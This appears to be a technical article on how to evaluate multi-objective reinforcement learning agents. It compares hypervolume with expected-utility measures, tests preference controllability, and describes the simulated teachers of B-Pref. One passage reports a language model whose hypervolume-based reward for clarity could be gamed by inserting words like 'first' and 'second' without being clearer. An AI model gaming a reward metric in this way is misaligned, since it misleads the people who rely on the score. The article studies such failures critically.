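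Errors in the estimated values made the problem worse. A small error can lead to only a slightly worse action for a user with linear utility, but it can cause a huge loss for a user with non-linear utility. In Ding and colleagues' example, the user's utility is the value of the second objective, minus 100 if the first falls below a threshold. One action is worth (10, 5) and another (8.5, 6). With a threshold of 8.8 (the article prints 0.88, but its arithmetic only works for a number between 8.5 and 9), overestimating the second action's first value by 0.5 makes that action look better. The user then gets −94 instead of 5.

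Users who care about single runs need an agent that keeps track of what it has earned so far. Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025), in *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function*, tested this on LadderWorld, a task in which the agent travels along two parallel rails joined by rungs. Each step forward earns a point for the first objective on one rail and for the second objective on the other. Crossing between rails slightly lowers both totals, and the user's utility is the smaller total. Because moves sometimes fail, a fixed plan can leave one total too low, so the agent has to check its totals to know when to cross. Peng and colleagues' method includes these totals in the agent's input and learns to predict the final utility directly. It did better than two earlier methods for such users, both on LadderWorld and on the standard Fishwood test.

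### When no utility function fits

Both EUM and maximum utility loss assume that a utility function can represent each user's preferences. Rodriguez-Soto, who gave the example of a user who ranks safety strictly above performance, also derives conditions under which a weaker representation exists, called a quasi-representative utility function. This function has the same best policies as the user's preferences, for users who care about averages or single runs.

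That is enough for training an agent for one known user, because maximising the function leads to a policy the user would rank first. It may not be enough for evaluation. A solution set often lacks the user's ideal policy, so the evaluator needs to know which of the remaining policies the user would choose, and a function that only has to get the best policies right may not show this. EUM also requires numbers for how much better one policy is than another for each user, because it averages utility across users. For a user who puts safety first, an evaluator can avoid inventing those numbers by reporting separately how safe the safest policy in the set is and how well the set performs at that level of safety.

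## Why a high score can belong to policies no user would choose

The measures described so far disagree about which of the delivery robot's three solution sets is best:

| Measure | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0), higher is better | 35 | 20 | 25.49 | A |
| Sparsity, lower is better | 41 | 180.5 | 0.02 | C |
| Additive epsilon, lower is better | 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 | A |
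| Coverage ratio at 5% tolerance, higher is better | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.67 | A |
| EUM, uniform linear users, higher is better | 7.75 | 8.125 | 5.025 | B |
| Maximum utility loss, linear users, lower is better | 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 | B |
| Utility for an owner with min(speed, care), higher is better | 5 | 1 | 5 | A and C |

A and C both beat B on hypervolume, and C also beats B on sparsity, yet every user with a linear utility function prefers B to either of them. B's advantage over A is only 0.25 to 0.5 points, depending on the user's weights.

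### How volume and preference come apart

A leads B by 15 because A's compromise covers a square from (1, 1) to (5, 5), with an area of 16, that B does not cover, while B's extremes cover two thin strips that A misses, each with an area of 0.5. Every linear owner would gain from the strips by switching to B, because each of them picks one of the extremes. None of them would pick the compromise, so they get no benefit from the square.

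The same thing can happen with any solution set:

1. Hypervolume adds up all the volume that a set dominates, whether or not any user's utility depends on it.
2. A user gains from an extra policy only if they prefer it to everything already in the set.
3. A policy in a dent can dominate new volume without being any linear user's favourite, so it raises hypervolume and leaves all of these users exactly where they were.
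4. This extra volume can outweigh a loss on the policies that users do choose. The dominance guarantee rules that out only when one set dominates the other, and neither A nor B does.

The mismatch can be much larger than in this example. Adding many policies to A, spread just inside the straight line from (10, 1) to (1, 10), would bring its hypervolume close to 59.5, nearly three times B's, but every linear user would still prefer B.

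Hayes and colleagues conclude that hypervolume doesn't apply when utility is known to be linear. They also object that a new policy at the far end of an objective can add a lot of volume even if it hardly interests the user, while a valuable policy close to existing ones may add almost none.

For linear users, the evaluator can prevent these reversals by including all random mixtures of a set's policies before measuring its volume. B then scores 65.1, A 59.5 and C 25.5, which is the order every linear user would put them in. In general, if every linear user does at least as well with one set as with another, mixtures from the first set match or dominate everything in the second, so the first can't have less volume. But the volume of these mixtures means little to a customer who sends a single parcel and would get only one of the mixed policies.

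### The case for hypervolume

Evaluators often don't know who the users will be. In *Multi-Objective Generative Optimization via Expected Hypervolume Fine-Tuning*, Guevara, De Santi and colleagues (2026) train programs that propose new molecules. They note that the most useful compromise may be unknown until experiments or later preferences reveal it. Methods that need a distribution over preferences have to guess one, which gets harder with more objectives.

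A wrong guess about users' utility functions can mislead as badly as hypervolume does. An evaluator who reports only the EUM for linear users would recommend B, and the report would omit the 4 points that an owner with utility min(speed, care) loses by choosing it. If all the owners have this utility, hypervolume with reference point (0, 0) ranks A and B correctly, while linear EUM reverses their order.

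However, hypervolume is not free of assumptions about users. *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* (2020) proves that it equals an average utility over a particular population, multiplied by a constant. For policies at least as good as the reference point r on every objective, and with k objectives,

H(S, r) = cₖ × average over λ of [ max over v in S of ( minᵢ (vᵢ − rᵢ)/λᵢ )ᵏ ].

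Here λ is a direction from the reference point, drawn uniformly at random from all directions in which no objective gets worse, and cₖ depends only on the number of objectives. Each direction represents an imaginary user who wants speed and care in a fixed ratio, both measured from the reference point, and who gains nothing from more of either one alone.

When the reference point is (0, 0), about 75% of these imaginary users prefer A to B, 13% prefer B, and the rest get the same from both. When it is (−20, −20), 11% prefer A and 78% prefer B. Moving the reference point changes what the imaginary users want, which helps to explain why B overtakes A when the evaluator moves it far away.

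The exponent k also makes this population of users odd. With six objectives, a user who gets twice as far from the reference point counts as having 64 times the utility. Few evaluators would deliberately choose such users, so "no assumption about users" is better described as an unexamined assumption.

### How often the rankings differ in practice

Hayes and colleagues compared the two measures on their dam-control example while training a population of policies for 30 iterations. In each iteration, their method sampled 50 policies, ran each one 10 times, and adjusted the population to produce more policies that were undominated and far from their neighbours. They calculated hypervolume with the worst return found during training as the reference point, and EUM for users with linear utilities and uniformly distributed weights.

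Expected utility and hypervolume both levelled off after about 15 iterations, but at iteration 7 expected utility almost doubled while hypervolume rose by only 30%. Hayes and colleagues take this as evidence that hypervolume correlates with improvement but doesn't reflect the user's utility.

The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. The plotted expected utilities are negative, so "almost doubled" probably means that the average loss roughly halved. Adding a constant to the rewards would change the expected-utility percentage, and moving the reference point would change the hypervolume percentage. The two measures also moved in the same direction, so the experiment doesn't show a higher hypervolume for a set that is worse for users.

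Comparisons of several methods provide a better test. Liu and colleagues report both measures for up to six methods on each of ten tasks. Shi, Lynch and Agapitos, in *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, do so for eight methods on six simulated-robot tasks. The published averages give these counts:

| Study | Tasks | Tasks with a different winner | Pairs of methods in opposite order |
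|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 11 of 102 |
| Shi and colleagues | 6 | 2 | 9 of 168 |

The two measures therefore rank about 7% of the pairs differently. The most striking case is in Liu and colleagues' results for a simulated ant with three objectives, where GPI-LS came last of six methods on hypervolume but second on expected utility. Its hypervolume was 5.5 million ± 8.1 million, though, so its last place may be due to a few bad training runs.

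Other recent comparisons show milder disagreements. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests an existing method with and without a new way of reusing experience. On the half-cheetah, the method has higher hypervolume without the addition, but expected utility is about the same. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a language model to follow weights written into its prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. In their main comparison, their model has the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives, but the highest reward under the requested weights on only two. The exception is a summarisation task where the objectives hardly conflict.

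The high level of agreement has two likely explanations. First, some methods are so much better than others that almost any measure will show it. In Shi and colleagues' results for a hopping robot with three objectives, the highest hypervolume is over 30 times the lowest. Second, most of the methods train their policies for linear users, so they are unlikely to fill dents with policies those users would ignore. The agreement may not extend to methods that optimize hypervolume directly.

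### When hypervolume becomes the training target

Suppose a training program has found the robot's policies (10, 1) and (1, 10), which have a hypervolume of 19. It could look for the compromise (5, 5), which would add 16, or raise the higher score of each existing policy by half a point, which would add 1. A program rewarded for hypervolume would pursue the compromise, even though linear owners would gain nothing from it and an average of 0.375 from the other option.

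Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Hypervolume-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built an early agent of this kind in 2013. It keeps a list of the estimated return vectors of the actions it has taken in an episode, and usually picks the next action whose vector would add the most hypervolume to that list. They compared it with agents trained for linear weights and for Chebyshev weights, which judge a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. These are the results on the original Deep Sea Treasure:

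| Training method | Hypervolume | Treasures found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 1,040 | 5 |
| Chebyshev weights | 959 | 8 |
| Linear weights | 762 | 2 |

The hypervolume agent scored highest on hypervolume but found fewer of the ten optimal trips than the Chebyshev agents. Van Moffaert and colleagues say this agent found good solutions more consistently but could be improved by spreading them out more.

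The agents that used linear weights found the nearest and the farthest treasure, the only two that users with linear utilities want, yet they had the lowest hypervolume. The farthest treasure alone gives a hypervolume of 744, and the nearest adds only 18, or 2.4%. If these users' weights are uniformly distributed, about 13% of them would choose the nearest treasure.

Shi and colleagues use hypervolume less directly. Their method trains several policies, each responsible for a range of linear weights. At each stage, it predicts how training on particular weights would change the returns, then trains on the weights with the largest predicted hypervolume, adding a bonus for weights where the prediction is uncertain. The method still trains every policy for some user with linear preferences, and hypervolume only affects which users' weights get the most training.

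This probably limits the harm. The method had the highest hypervolume on five of the six tasks and the highest expected utility on three. On the three-objective hopper task, a version that chose its weights at random had 20% less hypervolume but 2.5% more expected utility. These are averages over three runs, so the small difference in utility could be due to chance.

Guevara and colleagues reward each proposed molecule in proportion to the hypervolume it is expected to add to nine others drawn from the current model. They also use hypervolume to decide which training checkpoint to keep, and then to compare methods. Their method came first on all five tasks. They applied the same selection rule to rival methods where possible, which makes the comparison fairer. They also report how varied and chemically valid the molecules are, but not how many a chemist would choose.

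A model trained to increase hypervolume can also exploit a badly chosen objective. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusts a language model's reward according to how much hypervolume its latest version adds. One objective is clarity, scored by a rule that looks for steps marked by words such as "first" and "second". The model can therefore gain volume by using those words, even if readers find its answers no clearer. The method also needed a minimum reward, because giving no reward to versions that added no volume led to longer answers with worse accuracy and formatting.

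### Auditing a high score

An evaluator can look for these problems using the return vectors already collected.

**The evaluator should name a user for each policy.** In A, an owner who puts 90% of the weight on speed would choose the fast policy, and one who puts 90% on care would choose the careful one. No owner with a linear utility would choose the compromise, so the evaluator has to describe someone else who would, such as the customer with utility min(speed, care). With many objectives, linear programming can find weights that make a policy the best choice or prove that none exist. If the evaluator can't think of a plausible user for a policy, they should recompute the hypervolume without it. Without its compromise, A's score falls from 35 to 19, just below B's.

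**An evaluation should report how many users would choose each policy and how much they would lose without it.** Suppose 90% of owners are uniform linear users and 10% have utility min(speed, care). Then 45% choose A's fast policy, 45% choose its careful policy and 10% choose its compromise. Each owner in the last group would lose 4 points if the compromise disappeared. Shares alone can mislead. Half of all uniform linear users choose each of C's two policies, but none would lose more than 0.1 if their favourite disappeared, because the two policies are nearly the same.

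**Change the reference point and the population.** Here are the robot's scores under several choices:

| Measure and assumption | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 35 | 20 | 25.49 | A, C, B |
| Hypervolume from (−20, −20) | 835 | 840 | 627.49 | B, A, C |
| EUM, uniform linear owners | 7.75 | 8.125 | 5.025 | B, A, C |
| EUM, linear owners with weights on speed from 0 to 0.4 | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5 | B, A, C |
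| EUM, 90% uniform linear and 10% min owners | 7.475 | 7.413 | 5.023 | A, B, C |
| EUM, min owners only | 5 | 1 | 5 | A and C tie, then B |

Researchers sometimes do part of this check. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* recomputes hypervolume from two reference points on a lunar lander task with five objectives. The paper's method ranks first both times, but its lead shrinks from 8 times the runner-up's hypervolume to about 4 times when the reference point moves farther away. The first-place ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the lead.

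The evaluator should flag every ranking that changes with the reference point or the population. A never falls behind C in the table, but C narrowly overtakes it when the reference point is (1, 1). The order of A and B depends on both the reference point and the population, so the evaluator shouldn't name an overall winner between them. The evaluator also needs to find out how common min owners are, because adding a share of about 8.6% to a population of uniform linear owners is enough to reverse the order of A and B.

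## Checking that the agent does what the stated preference asks

Under EUM, each user picks their favourite policy, but a preference-conditioned agent makes that choice for them. The evaluator therefore also has to check which behaviour each request produces.

### What users get when the agent chooses

Suppose two delivery robots can both produce the return vectors (10, 1) and (1, 10). The obedient robot drives fast when its owner puts more than half of the weight on speed, and carefully otherwise. The reversed robot does the opposite, perhaps because a programmer swapped the two weights. Both robots have a hypervolume of 19, measured from the reference point (0, 0), and an EUM of 7.75 for owners with linear utilities and uniformly distributed weights.

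Realised expected utility tells them apart. If v_w is the return vector the agent earns after receiving the weights w, then

realised expected utility = average over w of [ w · v_w ],

where w · v_w is the weighted sum of those returns. EUM instead takes the maximum weighted sum over all the agent's return vectors. The obedient robot's realised utility is 7.75, the same as its EUM. With the reversed robot, an owner whose weight on speed is above one half gets the careful policy, which is worth 10 − 9w. The average w among these owners is 0.75, so they get 3.25 on average. By symmetry, so do the others. A robot that ignores the weights and tosses a coin before each delivery gives every linear owner 5.5 on average, so the reversed robot is worse than one with no preference input at all.

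Realised utility can't exceed the EUM of the same return vectors, and the gap between them is the utility users lose because the agent chose for them. The reversed robot has a gap of 4.5. Its owners could close it by stating the opposite of what they want, because the robot has the right behaviours but matches them to the wrong requests. The coin-tossing robot has no gap because it has no better behaviour to offer.

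Papers use the same name for both quantities, so readers should check the formula before comparing scores. De las Heras Molins and colleagues define expected utility with the maximum, and warn that this overstates what a preference-conditioned agent can deliver. Bonin, Strickland and Durand leave the maximum out of their definition of EUM in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Ambadkar and colleagues describe expected utility as average performance over sampled weights, which fits either definition.

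If a user's utility is non-linear, the evaluator also has to decide which weights the user would enter. An owner with utility min(speed, care) gets a utility of 1 from the obedient robot whatever weights they choose.

### Comparing the proportions of weights and returns

Realised utility depends on both how good the agent's policies are and whether it follows instructions. Some researchers want to measure instruction-following separately, and call it controllability. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, argue that multi-objective agents often lack precise control over trade-offs, and make this control a goal of training. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, apply the idea to language models. They call a model controllable if its behaviour varies systematically with the user's stated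 preferences and is consistent with them.

One common measure is the cosine similarity between the weights and the returns:

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (|w| |v|),

where |w| is the length of the vector w, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when the returns are in the same proportions as the weights, and it gets smaller as the proportions diverge.

*PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022) used the cosine during training to correct for mismatched units. In its example, a user puts a weight of 0.9 on energy efficiency, scored from 0 to 1, and 0.1 on latency, scored from 1 to 10. One action is worth (0.9, 1) and another (0.1, 10). The second action has the higher weighted sum, 1.09 to 0.91, although the user seems to care mostly about energy. When each sum is multiplied by its cosine, the first action scores higher, 0.68 to 0.13. Rescaling latency to 0–1 would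 also have fixed the problem.

Basaklar and colleagues acknowledge that not every Pareto front aligns with the weights, so their method first maps the weights onto proportions the front can provide. An evaluator who skips this step may penalize an agent for missing a trade-off that no policy can achieve.

The cosine is also highest when returns are proportional to the user's weights, but a user with linear utility wants the largest weighted sum. Suppose the obedient robot could also produce the compromise (5, 5). An owner who puts 0.6 on speed values the fast policy at 6.4 and the compromise at 5, but the cosine is 0.88 for the fast policy and 0.98 for the compromise. An agent could therefore raise its cosine by switching to the compromise, which this owner likes less.

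He and colleagues' illustration of controllability has the same ambiguity. In Fishwood, a fisherman divides his time between fishing and gathering wood. They trained ordinary single-reward agents for nine weightings, from 0.1 to 0.9 on wood, and one objective dominated the solutions. If each hour of fishing or gathering brings a fixed average yield, the front is a straight line, and a user with linear utility does best by spending all day on whichever activity has the higher weighted yield. He and colleagues nevertheless treat the result as a failure to follow the preferences. Their own method adds a penalty for the distance between the rewards and the preference vector, and its solutions came close to the requested proportions. It suits people who use the numbers as target proportions, whereas a weighted sum suits people who use them as exchange rates. The evaluator has to know which of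 these meanings the agent's instructions give.

Even where proportions are the right goal, the cosine is a crude measure. It can't fall below zero if all returns are positive, so even the reversed robot averages 0.42. The coin-tossing robot averages 0.88, not far below the obedient robot's 0.94. The cosine also doesn't show whether a robot was too fast or too careful, since both extreme policies score 0.77 when the owner asks for equal weights.

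### Ranking weights and returns

De las Heras Molins and colleagues recommend measuring each objective separately with a rank correlation. The evaluator runs the agent with n different weightings and ranks them twice, by the weight on the objective and by the return earned on it. Spearman's coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks. Without ties it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D² / (n(n² − 1)),

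where D is the difference between a weighting's two ranks. A score of 1 means that the return always rises with the weight, −1 means that it always falls, and 0 means that there is no overall trend. Kendall's coefficient, which de las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest as an alternative, compares the weightings in pairs. Without ties, it is the share of pairs in which the higher weight earns the higher return, minus the share in which it earns the lower one.

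For example, *PCHC* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a humanoid robot that gets up after falling. The user divides the weight between saving energy and withstanding disturbances.

| Weight on saving energy | Average energy used (joules) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 463 | 62% |
| 0.75 | 481 | 68% |
| 0.50 | 518 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 583 | 92% |
| 0.00 | 666 | 97% |

Every row is in the right order, so ρ is 1 for both objectives, but ρ doesn't measure the size of the changes. Lowering the weight from 0.50 to 0.25 raises success by 16 points and uses 65 more joules, while lowering it from 0.25 to zero raises success by only 5 more points and uses another 83 joules. The table also shows a gain for users that rank correlation alone would not have shown. With equal weights, the robot used less energy and succeeded more often than a comparison robot without a preference input, which used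 550 joules and succeeded 69% of the time.

A rank correlation can rate a useless control above a useful one. If a robot's speed rises steadily from 5.00 to 5.01 as the weight on speed goes from 0 to 1, its Spearman's ρ for speed is a perfect 1, though the weight barely changes the speed. An obedient robot with only two behaviours, the slower for the lower half of the weightings and the faster for the upper half, scores less because of the ties at each speed. Its ρ is about 0.87, and its Kendall coefficient, with the usual correction for ties, is about 0.71.

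With three or more objectives, the best policy's return on an objective can fall as the weight on that objective rises. In the earlier three-objective example, the delivery robot's fast, compromise and careful policies scored (10, 1, 2), (5, 5, 4) and (1, 10, 1) on speed, care and energy saved. An owner with weights (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) prefers the fast policy, which saves 2 points of energy. An owner with weights (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) cares more about energy but prefers the careful policy, which saves only 1. A robot that chooses the best policy for each owner therefore seems to disobey their preferences on energy.

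If an objective's weight rises while the other weights keep the same ratio to each other, a perfect agent for linear users never gets a lower return on that objective, because the choice is between that objective and a fixed mixture of the rest. The return can fall when the ratio changes, but these exceptions average out if the weightings are spread evenly over all possibilities. A strongly negative correlation between weight and return in such a test therefore still points to a fault.

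### The ordering score

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphAllocBench*, turn rank correlation into a single number called the ordering score. Their test is a simulated city whose planner allocates resources such as water, food and labour to competing demands. For each objective, the evaluator raises its weight from 0 to 1 in steps and fills in the other weights at random. The evaluator then computes the Spearman correlation between the resulting sequence of returns and the same sequence sorted from lowest to highest, and rescales it:

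ordering score = average of (ρ + 1) / 2 over all objectives and repetitions.

The algorithm handles sequences with constant returns separately. For other sequences, a score of 0.5 means no correlation, but readers could easily think it means the agent partly follows the preference. Averaging over objectives can also hide a negative correlation on one of them. If ρ is 1 on three objectives and −1 on a fourth, the score is still 0.75.

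Jiang and colleagues compared a standard neural network with two designed to process graphs. On the three largest problems, which have 100 demands and five objectives, the network with the highest hypervolume had the lowest ordering score. On one of these problems, the graph network with the higher hypervolume reached 33.7 million, against 7.9 million for the standard network, but its ordering score was only 0.54, against 0.82. Leaving aside any constant sequences, these scores correspond to average rank correlations of 0.08 and 0.64.

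Jiang and colleagues also report the share of an agent's solutions that are non-dominated when it receives an evenly spaced grid of requests. On the same problem, this share was 15% for the best graph network and 13% for the standard one. For about 85% of requests, a user could have done at least as well on every objective, and better on at least one, by making a different request. None of these scores shows which network gives users more of what they asked for. The graph network may still be the better choice if its worst solutions beat the standard network's best ones.

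### Three robots on every measure

These are the scores of the obedient, reversed and coin-tossing robots, assuming uniform linear owners who care about long-run averages:

| Measure | Obedient | Reversed | Coin-tossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 19 | 19 | 30.25 |
| EUM | 7.75 | 7.75 | 5.5 |
| Realised expected utility | 7.75 | 3.25 | 5.5 |
| Average cosine | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
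| Rank correlation on each objective | 0.87 | −0.87 | undefined |

The robot that ignores its owners has the highest hypervolume. Its rank correlation is undefined because its long-run returns never change, and a correlation can be computed only if both lists vary.

Varied behaviour isn't enough for control either. Ambadkar and colleagues train their agent with a penalty that pushes its actions to differ more when two requests are farther apart. This discourages the agent from behaving the same way for everyone, but the obedient and the reversed robot would receive the same penalty, so the agent has to learn the right direction from its rewards.

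### Three games

De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained and compared three agents in each of three games: Tetris, a version of Snake in which many snakes compete for food, and a simplified MOBA, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The first agent receives the user's weights, the second is the same kind of agent without that input, and the third is an ordinary single-reward agent. Only the first can respond to a preference, so a measure of controllability should distinguish it from the other two every time.

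They trained each agent with 30 random seeds and scored the best runs. The evaluation used 30 evenly spaced weightings, with 4 episodes per weighting in Snake, 128 in the MOBA and 2,048 in Tetris. In this table, "without weights" means the better of the two agents that ignore preferences:

| Game | Hypervolume, with weights | Hypervolume, without weights | Cosine, with weights | Cosine, without weights |
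|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 0.37 | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Snake | 1.02 | 1.17 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Tetris | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

In two of the three games, hypervolume was higher for an agent that ignores preferences than for one that responds to them. The cosine was tied in Snake and only slightly higher for the responsive agent in the other two games. The responsive agent had the worst sparsity in all three games because its behaviour varied more.

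The MOBA result is weaker evidence against hypervolume than it looks. De las Heras Molins and colleagues rescaled the returns to run from 0 to 1 and put the reference point 0.1 beyond the nadir. If that point was at −0.1 on each of the three objectives, the highest possible hypervolume was 1.1³ = 1.331. The single-reward agent scored 1.330, so it must have come close to the best observed result on all three objectives. Its expected utility was also higher, 2.31 against 1.69, even though the formula with the maximum favors the responsive agent. Most users would probably have been better off with the single-reward agent, even though it ignored their preferences. Hypervolume correctly ranked this agent as the better player, but it couldn't show that the agent's preference control didn't work.

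The rank correlations show which of the responsive agent's controls worked:

| Game | Rank correlation for each objective |
|---|---|
| MOBA | gaining experience 0.74, staying alive 0.52, destroying towers 0.06 |
| Snake | avoiding collisions 0.96, eating food −0.16, eating other snakes' remains −0.66 |
| Tetris | clearing several lines at once 0.87, dropping pieces quickly 0.73, rotating pieces 0.70 |

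All three controls worked in Tetris. In Snake, a user who asked for fewer collisions got them, but one who asked the agent to eat more remains usually got an agent that ate fewer. The average of the three Snake correlations, 0.05, doesn't describe any of them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem with the reward design. The agent earned only 0.01 points for eating remains, compared with 0.1 for food and a penalty of 1 for a collision, so the signal may have been too weak to learn from.

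Scoring only the best runs does not show how often training produces an agent with working controls. Those runs were also chosen by game performance and by returns under equal weights, neither of which measures control. To assess how reliable a training method is, an evaluator should compute the correlations for every seed.

### Preferences abandoned during training

A change to the training method can damage an agent's response to some preferences without affecting its response to others. Bonin and colleagues found this with hindsight relabelling. Many agents store their past experience and learn from it repeatedly. Relabelling replaces the preference weights the agent was given with weights that match the trade-off it achieved, as if the user had asked for that trade-off.

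Suppose a hopping robot receives equal weights for speed and energy, but shuffles forward and falls over after a few steps. Relabelling treats the shuffle as an example of what some user wanted. If this happens often, the agent learns mostly about the few trade-offs it happened to produce and forgets the rest.

Bonin and colleagues tested four algorithms on nine tasks, for 36 combinations, and trained nearly all of them with at least 16 seeds. They counted a combination as harmed if relabelling lowered realised expected utility by at least half a standard deviation and the confidence interval excluded zero. By this standard, relabelling harmed 19 combinations, improved one and had no clear effect on 16. The largest loss, on the half-cheetah, was about four standard deviations.

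To see how many preferences were affected, they introduced abandoned preference mass (APM). It is the share of weightings for which an agent's utility U(w) is less than 90% of the utility U₀(w) from a baseline agent, here one trained without relabelling:

APM = share of w with U(w) < 0.9 × U₀(w).

APM averaged 69% in the harmed combinations and was only 10% in the one combination that relabelling improved. Across all combinations with usable data, a higher APM went with a larger loss of utility (rank correlation −0.73). This correlation is partly built in because both numbers come from the same returns, and Bonin and colleagues don't present APM as an independent explanation. Counting how many distinct trade-offs the agent offered was less informative. In one hopper experiment, the agent kept a varied front but abandoned every preference because all its policies had become worse.

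The proposed repair stores a blend of 75% of the requested weights and 25% of the achieved trade-off. If the request was (0.5, 0.5) and the robot achieved (1, 0), the program stores (0.625, 0.375). With this same blend used for every task, average APM in the harmed combinations fell from 69% to 6%, and 16 of the 19 recovered. One of the 16 combinations that had not been harmed got worse. An experiment on the hopper supports the explanation that the agent needs to keep some of the original requests. Relabelling a random half of the stored experience did no harm, but relabelling all of it lowered performance by about 3.5 standard deviations.

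APM can miss disobedience, however. Bonin and colleagues computed it from saved fronts, taking the best point for each weighting, so it shows whether a suitable policy exists, not whether the agent uses it. The reversed robot would have an APM of zero with the obedient robot as the baseline. If the evaluator uses realised utility instead, about 94% of owners fall below the 90% line.

Like percentage gains in EUM, the 90% threshold also depends on where zero is. Adding 100 to every speed and care score would reduce that 94% to zero. If the baseline's utility is negative, even an identical agent counts as abandoning its users, since −10 is less than 90% of −10, which is −9. A threshold in points of utility avoids both problems.

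### Running the check

The evaluator should first fix the scale and order of the objectives, then run a sweep for each one. A sweep raises the objective's weight from 0 to 1, in ten steps for example, while keeping the other weights in the same ratio to one another. The evaluator runs enough episodes at each step to get a stable average, using the same starting conditions throughout.

The next step is to plot each objective's return against its weight. A flat line means that changing the weight has no effect, and a falling line means that the control works backwards. A sudden jump may be correct, as with the obedient robot, but users should know that small adjustments on either side of it have no effect. Li and colleagues' walking results show why the axes need clear labels. Their task description lists stride length before resistance to disturbances, but the robot took its longest strides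 at weights (0, 1) and its shortest at (1, 0). The table apparently lists the objectives in the opposite order, and a reader who missed this would conclude that the robot's controls were reversed.

The evaluator then draws a separate sample of weightings to represent users, runs the agent once for each, and calculates what every user would get from every request. This takes no further runs, only multiplication, and yields three averages:

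- the average over users who get the result of their own request, which is realised expected utility,
- the average over users who get the best result of any request, which is EUM,
- the average over all pairs of users and requests, which is what users would get if the agent received somebody else's weights at random.

These are 7.75, 7.75 and 5.5 for the obedient robot, and 3.25, 7.75 and 5.5 for the reversed robot. Realised utility below the random-request average means the controls do more harm than good. The evaluator should score each user's best request on episodes that weren't used to choose it, as with any policy selected because it looked best.

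Averages can hide a badly served minority, so the last step is to count the users who would be better off with a realistic alternative, such as a robot with fixed behaviour. Compared with the coin-tossing robot, the obedient robot leaves no owner with linear utility worse off, while the reversed robot leaves everyone worse off except an owner with equal weights. The evaluator should report the share of users who are worse off, the largest loss in points of utility, and the weights of the users who suffer it.

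If users can change their preferences while the agent is working, the evaluator should also test how the agent responds to a change. De las Heras Molins and colleagues switched the weights halfway through a 1,000-step game of Tetris, from rewarding dropped pieces and cleared lines to rewarding only rotations. The agent began rotating pieces much more often after a short delay, which they attribute to its memory of earlier steps. Such a delay is harmless in Tetris, but an owner who suddenly asks a delivery robot to take more care needs to know how long it will take to slow down.

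## Testing agents that learn from feedback with simulated teachers

A preference-conditioned agent receives its user's weights as numbers, but an agent that learns from feedback has to infer the user's preferences from answers to questions. The evaluator therefore also has to decide who answers them.

Training alternates between two steps until the budget of questions runs out. First, a teacher compares clips of the agent's behaviour, and a reward model learns from the answers to predict how much reward each action deserves. The agent then trains on the predicted rewards.

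People answer too slowly to serve as teachers when researchers want to compare many algorithms. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) allows up to 20,000 questions per training run on its robot-arm tasks. At ten seconds per answer, a run that used them all would take a person about 56 hours. Researchers would also need new answers for each algorithm, because each one produces different clips. And they have no direct access to a person's reward function, so they can't measure exactly how well an agent learned it.

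A simulated teacher avoids both problems. It instantly computes its answers from the benchmark's built-in reward, called the ground-truth reward, which the evaluator can also use to score the finished agent. Earlier studies mostly used a simulated teacher that never made mistakes. Lee and colleagues thought this was unrealistic and wrote one with adjustable faults.

### How the simulated teacher answers

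For each pair of clips, the program goes through four steps:

1. It adds up the ground-truth rewards in each clip. If both totals are below a threshold, δ_skip, it discards the question, like a person who sees nothing worth comparing.
2. If the totals differ by less than a second threshold, δ_equal, it calls a tie, and the reward model receives a label of one half for each clip.
3. Otherwise it picks a clip at random, using the Bradley–Terry rule. The first clip wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂))).
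4. It reverses this choice with probability ε.

G₁ and G₂ are discounted totals. If a clip has H steps and earns r_t at step t, then

G = Σ γ^(H−t) r_t.

The last step has full weight, and earlier steps count for less when γ is below 1. This reverses the usual discounting, which favours early rewards, to represent a person who mainly remembers how a clip ended.

The rationality constant β controls how reliably the program picks the clip with the higher total. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β approaches infinity it always picks the higher total. With β = 1 and γ = 1, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, it picks a clip that leads by 1 point 73% of the time and one that leads by 5 points 99% of the time. If ε is 0.1, the 73% falls to about 68%.

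### Six teachers

Lee and colleagues define a faultless teacher, the Oracle, and five others that each differ from it in one setting, so a drop in performance has a single known cause.

| Teacher | Setting | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | always picks the higher total |
| Stoc | β = 1 | errs mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | reverses one answer in ten, however obvious the pair |
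| Skip | δ_skip above 0 | discards pairs in which both clips do badly |
| Equal | δ_equal above 0 | calls close pairs ties |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | judges mainly by the end of the clip |

The appendix lists ε = 0 for the Mistake teacher, which is apparently a misprint, since that value would make the teacher identical to the Oracle.

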